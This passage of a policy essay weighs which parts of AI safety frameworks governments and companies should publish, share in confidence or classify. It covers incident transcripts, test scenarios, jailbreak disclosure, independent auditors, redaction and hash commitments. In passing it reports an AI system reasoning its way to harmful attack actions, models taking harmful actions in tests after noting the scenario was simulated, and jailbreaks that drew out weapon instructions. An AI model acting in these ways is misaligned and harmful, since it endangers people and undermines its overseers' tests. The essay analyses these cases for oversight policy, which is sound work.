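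The evidence for publishing is strongest for the causes of incidents, since one company's published account led another to find break-ins that the victims had missed. It is harder to decide whether to publish detailed stories and transcripts. Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that others could check its analysis, and researchers can learn things from it that a summary would leave out. But the transcript is also a long example of an AI system reasoning its way to harmful actions, and Tice and colleagues found that this sort of text could influence a model in training. Nobody has measured whether one transcript among trillions of words makes any difference. Marking such documents and filtering them out of training data is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

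Publication would do the most harm to test scenarios that are still in use. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the company could not be sure how they would behave on a real network. Such a result would be even harder to interpret if the model had learned the scenario from the web. This is a better reason for secrecy than any that applies to containment rules, and it also supports the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, but it applies only while examiners are using the scenario. Anthropic has already described one of its new tests in general terms, as a misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution is out of bounds. Other developers can build their own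 version from that description while Anthropic continues to use the original.

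## Which parts to publish, share in confidence or classify

A government can publish some parts of a framework, share others with vetted outsiders and classify the rest, an approach called graded disclosure. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, applied this idea to the White House framework in August 2026, the week it was due. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but she objects to secrecy about the procedure. She would let classification protect specific technical findings, but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

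She wants officials to publish:

- the kinds of capability that make a model "covered", the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director decides;
- a maximum length for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power;
- the criteria for choosing the organisations that get early access, of which there were already about 100;
- yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, with prompt notice of any restriction.

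Each review would end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay while officials gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different authority.

De Mooy takes encryption export rules as her precedent. For decades, the government published which key lengths the rules covered but kept its methods of assessing ciphers classified. A software company could check its key length to see whether the rules applied. She suggests a similar division for AI. A public threshold, based on computing power or on abilities such as automated hacking, would determine which models are reviewed, and classified tests would then measure those models. A company could avoid review by staying just below the threshold, but it would not learn which hacking tasks the NSA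 considers dangerous.

The encryption rules also weakened products, which De Mooy does not mention. Companies designed them to fit the published limits, so people abroad got web browsers with 40-bit keys, and ETSI's customers got radio ciphers weaker than advertised. An AI company could likewise keep its training under a published limit. De Mooy notes that a limit on computing power is easy to get around, because better algorithms need less of it and a little further training can add abilities without exceeding the limit. She would therefore use such a limit only to decide which models to examine, and would let officials update it.

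### Placing the six parts

De Mooy writes about the government's review and says little about a company's guards, chips or passwords. Swire's factors help to decide whether to publish, share in confidence or classify details of those: how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how quickly the defender can change the defence. The number of friendly readers who could use the document also matters. On these tests, a reasonable division is as follows.

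| Part of a framework | Publish | Share in confidence | Classify or keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | Procedures, time limits, access criteria, a screening threshold | Reasons for decisions on a particular model | The exact pass mark on a classified test |
| Catalogues of security controls | The controls and what each must achieve | What a company has installed and what it lacks | A few figures that would help a major intelligence service |
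| Detailed working of safeguards and containment | General design, kinds of request blocked | Code and training examples, for testers | Exact settings, decoys, alarm thresholds |
| Test questions and benchmarks | Subject, method, most retired questions | Questions in use, for auditors | Working attacks and weapons information |
| Results, incident reports and vulnerability reports | Outcomes, causes, repaired flaws | Raw records and unrepaired flaws | Findings that reveal an agency's own methods |
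| Keys and credentials | How staff issue and cancel them | Nothing | The keys and credentials themselves |

Rules have the strongest case for publication because developers cannot plan for rules they have not read, and citizens cannot judge them. Companies may aim just below a published threshold, but that is a reason to withhold only the threshold, not the time limits or appeals process. The export rules made a similar distinction. Whether to publish the threshold is still disputed, because De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether they will face a review. A public screen can give them that certainty only if it catches every model that the classified test would catch.

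The criteria for early access are also disputed. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the executive order never defines a "trusted partner" or limits how long such partners may have a model to themselves. One law firm soon urged companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A spy might use such criteria to choose which companies to infiltrate, but could already guess that power companies and banks would be among the partners.

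AES is the closest precedent for catalogues of controls. A public catalogue reaches start-ups and suppliers that would never get a confidential briefing, and a secret one with hundreds of holders would probably leak. The case for secrecy is that an intelligence service could use the catalogue to plan attacks on every company that follows it. This argument is strongest at the top of RAND's scale, where few outsiders could suggest improvements. For instance, the US government openly shields its equipment against electronic eavesdropping but has kept many of the exact limits on stray signals classified. A list of the controls one company still lacks is more dangerous than any general catalogue, so the company should show it only to its auditors until it has closed the gaps.

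It is harder to decide how much to disclose about how a safeguard works. Reviewers need to see the general design to notice that a defence will fail against an adaptive attacker, and attackers can learn a good deal by probing a public model. Secrecy helped a little in the MELON experiment. It is more useful for decoys and alarm settings, because intruders cannot safely probe them and staff can change them overnight. The NSA similarly designs its ciphers to survive disclosure and then classifies them. The examples used to train a classifier are the most debatable item. Attackers could search them for gaps, but so could honest testers, and Park and Park's model suggests that secrecy deters honest testers more. Sharing the examples in confidence with contracted testers is a fair compromise, although it excludes talented amateurs.

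The argument for keeping test questions secret is stronger than the argument for publishing them, because models can learn published questions and developers can train on them. But outsiders cannot spot a faulty question or check a score if the questions are secret. The nearest precedent is the DES tables, which people distrusted for years while IBM kept its design rules secret. Examiners can shorten the wait for outside checks by publishing questions when they stop using them, though the NSA might object that even retired questions would show how it breaks into computers.

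The evidence for publication is clearest for incident reports, since OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to discover break-ins of its own. But a report on an unrepaired flaw may help attackers before defenders, and withholding it may not stop them, as Bellovin found when he withheld his paper on the Domain Name System. A company can usually publish what happened and why within days, then add the technical details after the repair. Companies are more resistant to publishing results that reveal how they train their models, and agencies to publishing results that reveal how skilled they are.

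Nobody proposes publishing keys and credentials. The dispute in cryptography was over whether the government should hold copies of keys, as it would have with the Clipper chip. Giving officials up to 30 days' access to an unreleased model raises a milder version of that question. If a government password leaks, the developer should be able to cancel it as quickly as one of its own.

### Auditors who see what the public cannot

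Sharing in confidence depends on finding outsiders who can understand the material and will report honestly on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for sharing in confidence because the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the material would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing resources, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators study the material and publish evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 it began giving a team from the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's.

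A review that METR published the same month, under older and narrower terms, is a good test of the method. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

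Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

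The public could read both the review and the published report, which has an appendix describing how Anthropic monitors its models' use inside the company. Readers learned that the public evidence was too favourable, but without the withheld examples they could not tell whether the monitoring had missed a few trivial cases or something serious. Clipper's five reviewers also judged evidence that the public could not see, but they reassured the public, whereas METR raised a concern that readers could not have discovered themselves. The veto is still a weakness, because if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

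Confidential readers also catch ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report from February, it noticed that a survey summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It expected the company to revise the public version.

METR had far more access for its next assessment but published much less of the evidence. From August to October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not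 discuss.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) shows what a careful reader of the public material would have missed. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly increased research speed but had not doubled it. Its internal report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the internal report. The public statement sounded much more certain than the internal one, though it was not exactly false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder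 to check.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditors should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. She thinks the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for auditors simply to certify that a company is safe. If they publish their evidence, rival companies can copy what works, and scientists with no stake in the industry can join the debate. Readers can also judge the auditors, which makes it harder for a company to hire friendly ones. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR did not publish all its working from its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

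Other critics doubt that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties have not made it timid, but an evaluator that depends on a company's permission can still be shut out after a harsh report.

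Each additional auditor is also another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets needs security closer to that of the companies themselves, which small non-profits will struggle to afford.

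### Delay, and reporting jailbreaks

Some information needs to stay secret only for a while. An examiner can publish test questions after retiring them, and a company can describe a flaw after repairing it. Delayed publication fails when nobody sets a date for it, or when the person who wants the secret kept can keep postponing it. OpenAI's deadlines for disclosing incidents, for example, do not cover complex cases. Prompt disclosure matters more for AI than it did for ciphers because a model that staff use internally may, as Brinsa points out, be helping to build its successor before the public knows it exists. A six-month delay might then last for the whole period in which outsiders could have objected.

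Coordinated disclosure limits the delay before publication. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has received reports of software flaws, arranged repairs with all the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. No single company can suppress a finding reported there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade each report on one scale, warn every affected developer at once, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

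Most jailbreak reporting works much less well. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks. Their reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons forbid participants to disclose what they find, and Anthropic's ban applies even to flaws it has already fixed. A participant who finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

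Anthropic runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had suspended the model over such a jailbreak. They would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak has been fixed.

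An embargo is less useful for jailbreaks than for software flaws because a fix may block one wording but not similar ones. An embargo also does nothing for open-weight models already in circulation. A clearinghouse would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need the kind of security that METR found it needed to pay for.

### Cuts that grow and pieces that combine

Supporters of openness fear that redaction will expand until little is left. Each cut can look reasonable on its own, and the person making it will be blamed for a leak but not for leaving the public uninformed. METR's work shows that the amount redacted can vary widely. METR (2025) compared full and redacted drafts of an Anthropic report and found that the reasons the company had given publicly justified the cuts on balance. METR (2026) received a version of a later report containing five passages that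 were missing from the public one. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR could say that no hidden information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the important evidence.

That is not quite a trend, because the November assessment dealt with how fast Anthropic can improve its models. Rivals would value that information, so heavier cuts were likely. But the difference shows that a company may withhold the most information when outsiders most want to see it.

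Giving reasons for redactions, as California's law requires, makes such growth visible. METR does something similar with summary statements about whether hidden material affected a conclusion. Both methods are limited, because METR found that some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed. A reader who sees only "technical information, removed for security" cannot judge whether the reason is good, so someone with the full text has to, as METR did in 2025.

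People who favour secrecy have the opposite fear, that an enemy will combine harmless pieces into something dangerous. Suppose a company publishes the model of its servers in an environmental report, the name of its maintenance contractor in a tender, and the hours of its security patrols in a job advertisement. None of these would help a thief much alone, but together they could help him decide whom to bribe and when to break in. Intelligence officials call this the mosaic problem. The US government used a form of this argument in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The article's author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

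The mosaic argument is sound, but it has no natural limit because almost any fact could be part of some mosaic. Officials who rely on it should have to tell a cleared reviewer which pieces an attacker would combine and what the attacker would gain. Under that test, officials could easily justify keeping a data centre's guard rota secret, but not a time limit on government reviews, because it is hard to name anything an attacker would learn by combining that limit with other facts.

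### Proving later that nobody changed the document

The precaution suggested by the curve seeds is to publish the hash of a secret test, a short number that a hash function calculates from a file of any length. This works because anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, but recovering the file from the number, or finding a different file with the same number, would take an impossible amount of computing.

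A toy version fits on a pocket calculator. Suppose the NSA decides that a model is covered once it completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks. It picks a random number, 7412, and writes it after the threshold to make 307412. The toy hash squares this and keeps the remainder after division by 9973:

307412² leaves a remainder of 4290

The agency publishes 4290 before testing begins. When it retires the test, it releases 307412, and anyone can check that it produces 4290. If officials raised the threshold to 35 to spare a favoured company and released 357412 instead, the remainder would be 8503, which doesn't match the published number.

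The random number stops people from guessing the threshold. Without it, the agency would have published the hash of 30, which is 900, and a developer could have tried every threshold from 0 to 50 until one matched. The toy hash is still unsafe because it has fewer than 10,000 possible results, so a dishonest official could search for a random number that gave 35 the same hash. The number 7277 would work, since 357277 also leaves 4290. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, which makes such a search hopeless.

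A hash proves only that a file is the same one as before. The agency could publish hashes of 20 different thresholds and later reveal whichever suited it, so it has to commit to a single labelled file. It could also refuse to reveal the file, or lose it. A matching hash cannot show that the questions were good or that examiners used them. An auditor who watched the tests could confirm that the examiners used the file, and the hash would let the public check later that the file had not changed since.

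### Who decides what stays secret

All these tools can fail if the organisation that benefits from a secret also decides how long to keep it. In a RAND study, Mitch and colleagues drew on lessons from other dangerous industries to set out four ways to govern security at AI companies. They compare the four by how much protection each would achieve, how likely companies are to comply and how much it would burden industry.

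| Model | Who sets the requirements | Who checks | Security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Government inspectors and testers | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Federal procurement officials | Outside assessors | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and others | Outside auditors, then a committee | Medium to low |
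| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nobody is required to | Low |

Each model also affects who holds companies' secrets and who judges what they redact. Under enforced standards, companies would submit their security plans to the institute, so officials could overrule unjustified redactions. But one office would then hold every leading developer's plans, and spies would target it. Certification would leave the secrets less concentrated, but the companies writing the rules would share an interest in hiding embarrassing failures. Under self-regulation, each company would judge its own redactions, which is close to how most American disclosure worked in 2026.

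The model that offers the most protection also puts the heaviest burden on industry, and Mitch and colleagues let the choice of model depend partly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. A government could also combine models, for instance by letting companies keep their trade secrets under a light certification scheme but requiring them to show an inspector anything they withheld from a report on catastrophic risk.

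The government needs a check on its own secrets too. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would not be independent of the agency's parent. They would be well placed to find technical errors, but less so to object if the NSA kept a software flaw for its own use.

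In a better arrangement, the NSA could propose what to classify, because it knows best what an enemy could do with the material. A separate civilian body with cleared experts, such as the institute that Mitch and colleagues describe, could then review the decision and hear appeals from developers. That body would need enough technical expertise to question the NSA's advice. NIST was formally responsible for Dual_EC_DRBG but had only four cryptographers to do this. Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that a second set of cleared reviewers would add delay and increase the number of people who might leak.

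Some secrets would remain even then, and De Mooy wants penalties for officials who fail to report on them. An agency that missed a report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general (a department's internal investigator) and publicly log any extension. If it kept missing reports, its authority to run the programme would expire unless Congress renewed it.
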